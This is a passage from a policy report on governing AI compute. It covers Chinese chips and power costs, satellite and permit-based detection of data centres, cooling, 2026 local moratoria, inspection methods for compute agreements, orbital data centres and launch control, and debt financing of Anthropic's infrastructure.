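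Electricity adds only about 6 per cent to the cost of an efficient site, so even free power would save too little to make up for weaker chips. Chinese chips are also poor value for raw computing. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as many operations a second as one spent on Huawei's 950DT.

The argument that cheap power makes up for weaker chips is stronger for inference, because memory bandwidth often matters more there than raw computing power. A dollar buys about the same bandwidth from Huawei's chip as from Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 1.8 times as much power per unit of bandwidth as Nvidia's rack. Subsidised Chinese electricity costs about 60 per cent as much as American electricity, so the power bills for the same bandwidth would be nearly equal. If Huawei could make enough chips, China might run some models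 about as cheaply as the United States.

For now, Chinese companies are going abroad for chips. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies would rent foreign computing equal to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output. The October forecast predates US restrictions on such rentals, so the 2027 figure now looks doubtful, but it shows that cheap power at home did little to keep the work in China.

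A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 because China might have working EUV machines and the United States might be short of power. If electricity were plentiful in both countries, China would lose its advantage in power and would have to catch up in chipmaking.

### Can older production lines close the gap?

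Cheap power makes older production lines more attractive everywhere, since 7-nanometre chips use more electricity for the same work but can be made without EUV lithography. Patel objects that these chips also have slower connections and memory, so they perform worse than their operations per second suggest. DeepSeek, for example, spread a model over 160 chips to serve its users, and every exchange between chips takes energy as well as time.

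Huawei's large systems are a partial answer to this objection. The CloudMatrix connects more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, although each chip's link is less than half as fast. In the larger 8,192-chip system, however, distant chips share connections that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

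Huawei also uses its scarce HBM where it helps most. Inference has two stages. In *prefill*, the model processes the user's request, which takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory bandwidth. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, repeatedly reading its parameters from memory. Huawei gives the Ascend 950PR slower memory for prefill and reserves HBM for the 950DT, which can handle decode. This lets Huawei make more chips, though a 950PR's memory is only a fifth as fast as a B300's.

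Patel adds that Nvidia can copy most of these improvements. Huawei put two dies in one package to make a bigger chip, but a designer can do the same with 3-nanometre dies and get more computing from each die.

Huawei plans to start stacking Ascend dies in 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Epoch AI expects such chips to use more power than true 1.4-nanometre ones, but China could supply the extra power. Low yield would be a harder problem. Epoch AI calculates that a process that makes 70 per cent of small phone dies correctly would make only 12 per cent of large AI dies correctly. Each stack needs at least two working dies, so if Huawei paired them without testing them first, only about 1 per cent of the stacks would work.

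## Finding and regulating data centres on the ground

Chips that a government didn't stop at the factory or the border still have to go into a building with power and cooling. Much of what outsiders now know about these buildings comes from the electricity system. A developer who wants a grid connection has to tell the utility where the site will be and how many megawatts it needs, often years in advance, and the utility later records how much the site uses. If the site generates its own power, an overseer gets neither the early notice nor the usage record. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 were still planned to run entirely off the grid.

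### What an off-grid site still shows

Generating a gigawatt leaves plenty of evidence. Running a 1 GW site on diesel would take about 200 tanker trucks a day, so a developer would realistically need a gas pipeline or a very large solar field. Supplying a constant 1 GW from solar would require at least 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 60 to 80 square kilometres, an area larger than Manhattan.

Gas turbines also need air-quality permits in the United States, and anyone can compare a permit with photographs of the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus, its site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12.

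Building permits, chip deliveries and fibre-optic connections leave records too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to track important components, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching who buys data-centre equipment. These records help most when the country is willing to share them. A fibre connection alone is weak evidence because many businesses have one.

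Company announcements are less reliable than satellite images. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna said it had completed the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a satellite image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

### Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat

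A site that draws 1 GW of electricity turns nearly all of it into heat, which it has to release for as long as it runs. A site on the ground releases this heat into the air, with or without using water, while one in orbit would have to use radiators.

| Method | How it works | Water use | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling | Towers evaporate water into moving air | High | Low |
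| Closed loop with air-cooled chillers | The same coolant circulates repeatedly, while compressors and fans push its heat into the air | Little after the first fill | High, especially on hot days |
| Dry cooling | Fans blow air over pipes of warm coolant, without compressors | Little after the first fill | Low, but the air must be cooler than the coolant |

"Closed loop" can be confusing in planning disputes because it describes the coolant's path inside the site. The coolant still has to pass its heat to something outside the loop, and if that is a cooling tower, the site will use a lot of water.

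Evaporating a litre of water takes about 2.4 megajoules. A site that removed 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would therefore need:

1,000 megajoules a second ÷ 2.4 ≈ 417 litres a second

That is 36 million litres a day. Real towers also lose some heat by warming the air directly, which saves water, but operators have to flush the towers regularly to stop minerals building up, which uses more water.

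Developers with plentiful electricity can more easily save this water by switching to chillers. If chillers added 10 per cent to the power a 1 GW site needs, the extra electricity would cost about $61 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. That is less than 1 per cent of the $10 billion that Patel says a gigawatt of AI computing earns in rent, so a water shortage would rarely stop a developer who had enough power.

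### Why cooling equipment makes a poor chokepoint

A government would struggle to limit AI by restricting sales of chillers and cooling towers, because too many companies make them. Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin, Vertiv and Schneider Electric all sell large cooling systems, and there are many smaller manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the air-cooled chillers used at a small AI site also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. In the United States, buildings with central chillers contain 19 per cent of commercial floor space. A regulator would have to check all those buyers to find the few who were building data centres.

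A determined buyer also seems able to get cooling equipment quickly. xAI opened Colossus in 122 days, even though the site uses both cooling towers and chillers. That is only one case, however, and xAI may have paid heavily for speed.

Developers can also switch cooling methods. In January 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that Rubin systems could run on water at 45°C, which is warm enough for dry cooling in most climates, and shares in several chiller manufacturers fell. The parts that carry coolant to the chips are more specialised, but they are mostly pumps, pipes and metal plates, which many companies can make.

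### Measuring a site from above

Cooling equipment is much more useful for finding and measuring data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Even sites that start off the grid nearly always connect to it eventually, so most have a substation.

Epoch AI estimates heat from a count of cooling units and fans, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

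Some estimates are less accurate than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. Analysts had adjusted the model to fit those same sites, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. Amazon's standard design is hard to measure because it has no obvious fans outside.

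Images can also show whether a site is running. Many satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. In August 2026, Epoch AI used these smears to judge that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating. Thermal cameras show the heat a site gives off. SatVu, a British company, photographed a large American cryptocurrency mine and could tell which chillers and transformers were active, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's second satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, sharp enough to pick out individual buildings.

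Broader temperature maps are less convincing. Andy Masley describes a study that found the ground around data centres warmed by about 2°C on average when they began operating, with some effect up to 10 kilometres away. Waste heat can't easily explain warming that far away. Even 1 GW spread over a circle of that radius would add only about 3 watts per square metre, compared with roughly 200 from sunlight averaged over day and night. New roofs and car parks also warm up in the sun, so warmer ground doesn't prove that chips are running.

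### How small a site can be and still be found

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show exactly how small a data centre must be for the program to miss it, and recognising known data centres is easier than searching a whole country for unknown ones. But it makes sense that small sites are harder to recognise, because they use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

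| Computing power | Electricity | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very: only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Slightly: hospitals and hotels have them too |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units beside a container | Not at all: 43 per cent of commercial buildings have similar units |

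Utility records have the same problem. A data centre uses a steady amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

At Abilene's efficiency, even a 10-megawatt site would hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents, enough to perform the 10^26 operations of a recent frontier training run in about five months. If chips keep becoming 40 per cent more efficient each year, a site of the same size could perform the same run in about a month by 2031. A developer might also spread one run over several small sites.

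Some proposals would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors could enforce that limit only by following the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. If governments tracked all new chips from the factory, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

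The largest data centres are becoming more conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts for computing, followed by Colossus 2 with 946. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would pass 3,500 megawatts by mid-2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have about 2,300. Either growth will slow or someone will build a bigger site that Epoch AI doesn't yet track.

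Public tracking of data centres has improved quickly. In late 2025 Epoch AI followed 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026 it estimated that it covered 46 per cent, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. It now lists 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants could presumably do better.

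### The moratoria of 2026

The strictest American limits on data centres have come from local governments that weren't trying to regulate AI. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that state bills were struggling to pass, while towns and councils were having more success restricting data centres. New York became an exception in July, when it imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Long and Webb (2026) say in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that the industry feared other Democrats would copy it. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that other governors were hesitant, but that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (Heatmap News, 2026) looked at where statewide pauses might come next.

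Voters went further in November, when 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in eight states (Merino, 2026, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*). *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them, so the side favouring limits won 40 of the 41. By early December, a stricter New York bill was on its way to the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

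Some developers have filed federal lawsuits claiming that cities and counties wrote data centre moratoria to target particular projects (Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*). Others argue that officials exceeded their authority or denied them equal protection of the law (Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*).

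A case in Trenton, Ohio, will test whether a new limit can stop a project that already has its permits. About 80 per cent of voters there approved a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was building one that would need 250. It sued on 12 November, arguing that Ohio law protects developers who have valid permits and have already spent heavily on construction. If Prologis wins, towns will have to set limits before they issue permits, and they will be largely unable to stop the many projects already under way.

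### What cheap power would change for the neighbours

Residents object to data centres for several reasons, and plentiful electricity would answer only some of them.

| Objection | Effect of plentiful power |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Mostly removes it, if data centres pay for their own power and connections |
| Risk of blackouts | Removes it |
| Water use | Reduces it, because developers can afford chillers or dry cooling |
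| Noise | Can make it worse, because air cooling needs more fans and on-site turbines are loud |
| Air pollution | Depends on the source: gas turbines add to it, solar panels don't |
| Loss of land and views | Makes it worse if the site has its own solar field |
| Few permanent jobs, or dislike of AI | No effect |

Opposition to data centres would therefore continue, but it might lose supporters who live too far away to hear them and care mainly about their electricity bills. Moratoria on new data centres would probably become less common at state level but remain common in towns.

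Blocking individual projects would also do little to limit total computing. Prologis's 250 megawatts is less than 1 per cent of the AI capacity that existed worldwide at the end of 2025, and its tenant could look for space elsewhere. A blocked developer loses time, but Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build even gigawatt sites in two years or less. Each blocked project leaves chips in storage when powered sites are scarce, but if power were plentiful and chips were the limit, the chips would go to another site.

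Some of that movement would be to other countries. Uptime Institute found that North America's share of newly proposed capacity at large sites fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Local opposition may have contributed to this shift, but so did large projects abroad that developers might have announced anyway.

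Size limits meant to protect neighbours are also too high to restrain advanced AI. Trenton's new rule allows a 25-megawatt site, which could hold 25,000 to 31,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how much power goes to cooling. That is enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in two to three months.

### Siting and cooling on the five questions

| Question | Permission to build | Cooling equipment |
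|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce once power is plentiful? | In some places, but not worldwide | Probably not |
| Do few parties hold it? | One authority controls each site, but thousands of others could approve a replacement | No, many manufacturers sell it |
| Can users substitute something else? | Another town, state or country | Another cooling method or supplier |
| Can outsiders count it? | Yes above about 10 megawatts, poorly below | Yes, where it stands outdoors |
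| How soon does denial work, and for how long? | At once for new projects, but only until the developer builds elsewhere | Within months, until the buyer finds another supplier |

A national government could stop developers from moving between towns by requiring its own licence for every large site, though they could still go abroad. Such a licence would be more useful for collecting information, because the government could require owners to register their chips and admit inspectors.

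### Checking what happens inside

The simplest step is registration, in which the owner would declare the site's location, its power, the number and type of its chips, and who uses them. The European Union already makes data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report their energy and water use every year, so adding chips to those reports would extend an existing system. Officials could then compare the declarations with factory records.

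Inspectors would still have to check that the declarations were true. Signal delays can confirm roughly where a chip is, but someone has to visit the site to count the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that an owner could mix undeclared chips in with declared ones, keep them in a secret room or move them during the visit. To guard against this, inspectors can check the building's plans, seal racks, install cameras and measure whether the site uses more power than its declared chips need. Seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors.

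The hardest task is finding out what the chips are doing. The plan Barnett describes would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and constantly exchange results. This produces heavy, regular network traffic and makes the chips' power use rise and fall together. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load varies with users' daily activity. Inspectors could measure network traffic and power use without seeing the model or the data.

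Newer training methods make this difference harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a huge number of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing in a training run is inference. An inspector with only power and traffic measurements could mistake the run for a busy chatbot.

Inspectors could instead ask the owner to prove what the chips did. The owner would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used in each interval. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training on trusted machines and check that the results matched the saved copies. If the owner had falsified 10 per cent of the intervals, a check of 30 would miss every falsified one about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). But the rerun covers only the work that the owner declares, so inspectors would also have to account for all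 the time the chips were running. Small rounding differences between machines also complicate the comparison.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | What the owner says is there | Ready to use |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Whether the declared chips are there | Mostly ready, but owners would worry about trade secrets |
| Power and network measurements | Whether chips seem to be training a model | Needs testing against owners who disguise their work |
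| Rerunning declared work | Whether the owner described it honestly | Needs trials at full scale |
| Monitoring built into chips | What each chip is running | Least ready, because current chips probably can't resist tampering |
| Switching the chips off | That they are doing nothing | Ready to use |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, so governments could locate large sites well before they could reliably check what the chips were doing. If governments had to act before such checks were reliable, Barnett's last resort would be to disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power, which is easy to do. The owners would then lose all the income from serving customers.

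## Data centres in orbit and control of launch

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so a data centre on board needs no grid connection or local approval. It has to be launched by rocket, so launch replaces electricity as the scarce input.

The best orbit for a data centre follows the line between day and night on the ground below. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the AI strategy research group Forethought, estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. The panel also needs little battery storage, because the Sun hardly ever sets.

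### The plans in late 2026

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, to launch up to a million data centre satellites. SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November.

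SpaceX's data-centre satellites will be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The first will carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Musk expects it to reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027, but SpaceX's share-sale filing said 2028 at the earliest (Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*).

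SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040 (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). If each drew 145 kilowatts, as Nvidia's earlier GB200 rack does, 100,000 satellites would draw 14.5 GW. That is less than Patel expected the United States to add on the ground in 2026 alone. A million would draw 145 GW, nearly five times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

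Google's Project Suncatcher would fly the company's AI chips, called TPUs, in tight clusters of satellites. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied in March to launch up to 51,600 data centre satellites. The start-up Starcloud put a single H100 into orbit in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. China is making the constellation part of a wider military and intelligence strategy, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia.

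### What a gigawatt costs in orbit

Forethought compares the five-year cost of 1 GW of computing across scenarios. Each scenario includes the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware, so the differences in cost come from power, cooling, buildings, launch and upkeep.

| Scenario | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
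| Ground, solar panels and batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The fall in orbital costs depends on lighter equipment as well as cheaper rockets. Forethought assumes that engineers make the equipment 17 per cent lighter in the $100 scenario and 54 per cent lighter in the $50 one.

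Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today. Forethought estimates that 145 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, could carry about half a gigawatt of data centres a year. At 150 tonnes a flight, that implies:

145 × 150 tonnes ÷ 0.5 GW = 43,500 tonnes per gigawatt

At today's price, launching that much would cost about $65 billion, far more than building and running the same data centre on the ground. At $100 per kilogram it would cost about $4.4 billion.

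LaRivee and Petit (2026) give a less favourable estimate in their Atlantic Council article *In space, everyone can hear you stream*. They say that orbital data centres could cost seven to ten times as much as ground ones, though SpaceX might cut that premium by more than half. On Forethought's figures, orbital data centres would cost about three times as much at today's launch price.

Even if launch cost $100 per kilogram, orbit would save only $2.6 billion compared with the grid. A gigawatt of AI computing earns roughly $10 billion a year in rent, so a three-month delay would cancel the saving. Patel thinks that testing chips on the ground, then dismantling, launching and restarting the systems, could take six months longer than leaving them where they were tested.

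If electricity on the ground became plentiful, orbit would lose its main advantage. It would still avoid local opposition, but Patel thinks building in rural Texas is much easier than sending a data centre into space.

### How launch could become 15 times cheaper

Starship has two stages: a booster that lifts it off the ground and an upper stage that reaches orbit. Forethought assumes that the pair costs $90 million to build. If each stage flew ten times, one flight would use up $9 million of that and need another $5 million for fuel, repairs and other operations:

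$14 million ÷ 150,000 kg ≈ $93 per kg

With 25 flights per stage, the cost would fall to about $51. If SpaceX reused only the booster, the cost would be about $228, too high for data centres in orbit to compete. SpaceX typically flies its smaller Falcon boosters about 15 times, but it has never reused a Falcon upper stage. The dollar figures are SpaceX's own costs, and it could charge customers more.

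In November 2026 the launch tower caught a Starship upper stage for the first time, after 22.5 hours in orbit, according to Boyle's *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026). AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted* (2026) reports that the booster from the same flight missed its planned return to the tower, fell into the sea and exploded. SpaceX has now recovered each stage, but not both from one flight. A cost near $100 also depends on the upper stage's heat shield repeatedly surviving temperatures above 1,400°C without expensive repairs.

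### Cooling without air or water

Space is cold, but a vacuum can't carry heat away. A satellite has to pump coolant from its chips to large panels, which give off the heat as infrared light. The power that each square metre of a surface radiates is:

P = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a slightly warmer panel sheds much more of it. By Forethought's figures, a panel at 20°C radiates a total of 770 watts per square metre from its two sides and absorbs 137 from the Sun and Earth, so it removes a net 633. At 40°C it removes 866. A satellite drawing 145 kilowatts would need about 230 square metres of panel at 20°C, a little less than a tennis court.

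In the Brookings commentary *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) doubts that large data centres can be cooled this way. She cites a calculation that one would need about 200,000 square metres (2.15 million square feet) of radiators. By Forethought's formula, that area would shed about 126 megawatts of heat at 20°C. The two sources may therefore be consistent on the physics, and the harder question is how much the radiators weigh.

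Cooling data centres in orbit is manageable if launch becomes very cheap or radiators become much lighter. The radiators on the International Space Station remove about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks that carbon-fibre panels could remove 175 to 360, which would keep radiators below 5 per cent of total cost, but nobody has flown such panels at the scale a data centre needs. If radiators didn't improve, they would add about $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, which is more than orbit would otherwise save compared with grid power. At $50 per kilogram they would add $1.7 billion, and orbit would still be cheaper than the grid.

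Patel argues that running more power through each square millimetre of chip brings a small gain in computing but requires elaborate liquid cooling. Engineers already know how to provide that cooling on the ground, but it would be harder in orbit.

Inefficient chips are also more costly in orbit than on the ground, because a rocket has to lift the solar panels and radiators they need. A Chinese chip that uses 2.5 times as much energy for the same work would need about 2.5 times the weight of panels and radiators.

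### Broken chips and slow links

On the ground, technicians replace chips that fail. In orbit, a dead chip stays dead, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Using failure rates from a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips, Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9 per cent of its computing each year:

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38 per cent lost after five years

It allows for this by adding 38 per cent to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. The true rate could be higher because of radiation, or lower because there is no dust or humidity.

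New chips fail more often. Patel says operators have to pull out about 15 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwells after installing them, though some only need plugging in again. Musk answers that chips rarely fail once they have survived an initial period. An operator could run them on the ground first to find the faulty ones, but that would delay launch further.

Satellites also exchange data slowly. Today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres. On the ground, each chip in a Hopper cluster has a link of about 400 gigabits a second, and Patel says that the speed doubled with Blackwell and again with Rubin. A rack of 72 Rubin chips therefore has:

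72 × 1.6 terabits ≈ 115 terabits a second

Google hopes to get 1 to 2 terabits per second from each of Suncatcher's links by flying the satellites a kilometre or less apart. Each satellite would need roughly 60 to 115 such links to match the rack's bandwidth. Starcloud proposes to avoid the problem by docking 40-megawatt modules to a single station, which nobody has tried to build.

These limits make orbit better suited to inference than to large training runs. Many models fit on one rack, so a satellite could answer requests by itself. Patel cautions that developers increasingly spread models over hundreds of chips, and those models would need fast links even for inference. A rule based on a training compute threshold would not cover inference, which is likely to be most of what orbital data centres do.

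### Disagreement over timing

In early 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two years, "maybe three". Forethought thinks three to five years is plausible if Starship's development stays on track. It doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. This forecast assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first.

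Forethought's slow scenario has about 1,095 launches in 2031, carrying 4 GW. Its fast scenario has more than 10,000 launches in 2028 and up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030. The fast scenario already looks unlikely, because Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026 and made only its fifteenth flight in November.

Patel doesn't expect orbital data centres to make sense this decade, and suggests 2035 as a possible date. He argues that companies short of chips want to use each one as soon as it leaves the factory, and will care more about saving 10 or 15 per cent on energy once chips are plentiful. Forethought also expects chips to be scarcer than launches by the time Starship is ready, so he and Forethought differ mainly over how quickly rockets will improve and how much a few months' delay matters.

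### Who can refuse a launch

Launch has few suppliers. Forethought puts Starship's closest competitors three to five years behind. China expects to first fly its Long March 9 between 2030 and 2033, and Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes and has no reusable upper stage.

The American government can already limit Starship launches. In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 145 a year from its approved sites, enough for only half a gigawatt of orbital computing. Forethought estimates that the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbit to provide a substantial share of AI computing. The FAA could therefore restrict orbital computing by keeping the current limit, though the Trump administration has told agencies to speed up launch approvals.

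The FCC's licence is a weaker tool. SpaceX (2026) told the commission that its satellites would rely "almost entirely" on laser links, with radio only as a limited backup. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must stop any radio transmission that causes harmful interference, but ending the transmission wouldn't stop the chips from computing. The FCC can still restrict where the satellites go. It has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometres, and Riley notes that four of the six planned altitude bands are higher.

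The licence also gives SpaceX a reason to build faster, since missing any deadline would void it. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from such deadlines. A government that wanted slower growth would have to change the deadline condition.

Computers in orbit are still subject to law. LaRivee and Petit explain that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for satellites that their companies launch, so the United States has the authority and a duty to supervise Starmind. But the treaty has no rules for the data that satellites process, and LaRivee and Petit worry that orbit could become a "tax haven for data". Other countries can refuse to license ground stations on their territory, but SpaceX could send the results down somewhere else.

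### An AI company that controls the rockets

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the company with the cheapest route to orbit also develops frontier AI. It could launch its own data centres first, or charge rivals more for launches than it spends on its own. Tokos notes that OneWeb and Amazon Leo already depend on SpaceX's rockets, although they compete with its Starlink internet service. Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX and has expressed interest in orbital data centres, and Google has been in talks about them.

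A government that used launch to control data centres in orbit would need SpaceX's cooperation and would have to stop it from favouring its own AI business. The government could require SpaceX to offer rivals the same launch prices and waiting times, although auditors would need to know what each flight actually costs. LaRivee and Petit want Congress to review whether SpaceX is becoming a monopoly in infrastructure that matters for defence.

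### Inspecting a data centre nobody can visit

Outsiders can easily count orbital data centres because launches are public, and telescopes and radar can track satellites 70 metres long. They can also roughly estimate a satellite's maximum power from the area of its solar panels. A Starlink V3 satellite gets about 50 kilowatts from 257 square metres of panels, so 145 kilowatts would require around 740 square metres.

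Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because inspectors can't visit to check the network or install cameras. They could examine and register the chips before launch, and afterwards nobody could secretly add more or smuggle any to another country. But inspectors would have to rely on the operator's data for everything after launch.

Confirming a shutdown would also be difficult. Infrared telescopes might detect the radiators cooling when the chips stop, and astronomers have already complained about how bright the satellites will be in infrared. But this would be weaker evidence than an inspector's visit to a disconnected site on the ground. Shooting satellites down would be a dangerous way to enforce a rule because the debris could threaten unrelated satellites for years, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns.

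A launch ban would immediately stop the growth of data centres in orbit, and the existing satellites would wear out in about five years. Chips on the ground can stay in use longer because technicians can repair the equipment around them. But if power and sites on the ground were plentiful, companies would install the chips there instead of in orbit.

Controls on chips would work for data centres in orbit as well as on the ground, because both draw on the same limited chip production. Starmind's first satellite will use a version of a rack that Nvidia sells to ordinary data centres, and Suncatcher would use Google's TPUs. A register that recorded chips from the packaging plant onward would include these chips long before launch.

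## Using capital and credit as a lever

A gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs around $50 billion, more than most AI developers have in cash. They borrow much of the money, so a government could try to steer AI by regulating lenders, investors and loan guarantors. This would work only if developers couldn't easily raise the money elsewhere.

### How Anthropic's suppliers helped it borrow

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project by August. Investors had committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for five sites with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment.

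The chip loan doesn't go to Anthropic itself:

1. Lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, lend to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps design the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom repays the lenders it has promised to protect, up to about $29 billion.

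Developers such as the former Bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Hut 8 borrow to build data centers, which Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, rents and supplies to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss.

The building debt is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Chip debt brings the total to as much as $45 billion per gigawatt, so lenders are paying for most of the project.

### What the interest rates show

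The chip debt has three parts, which differ in who gets repaid first and whom Broadcom protects.

| Part | Amount | Interest | Repaid | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

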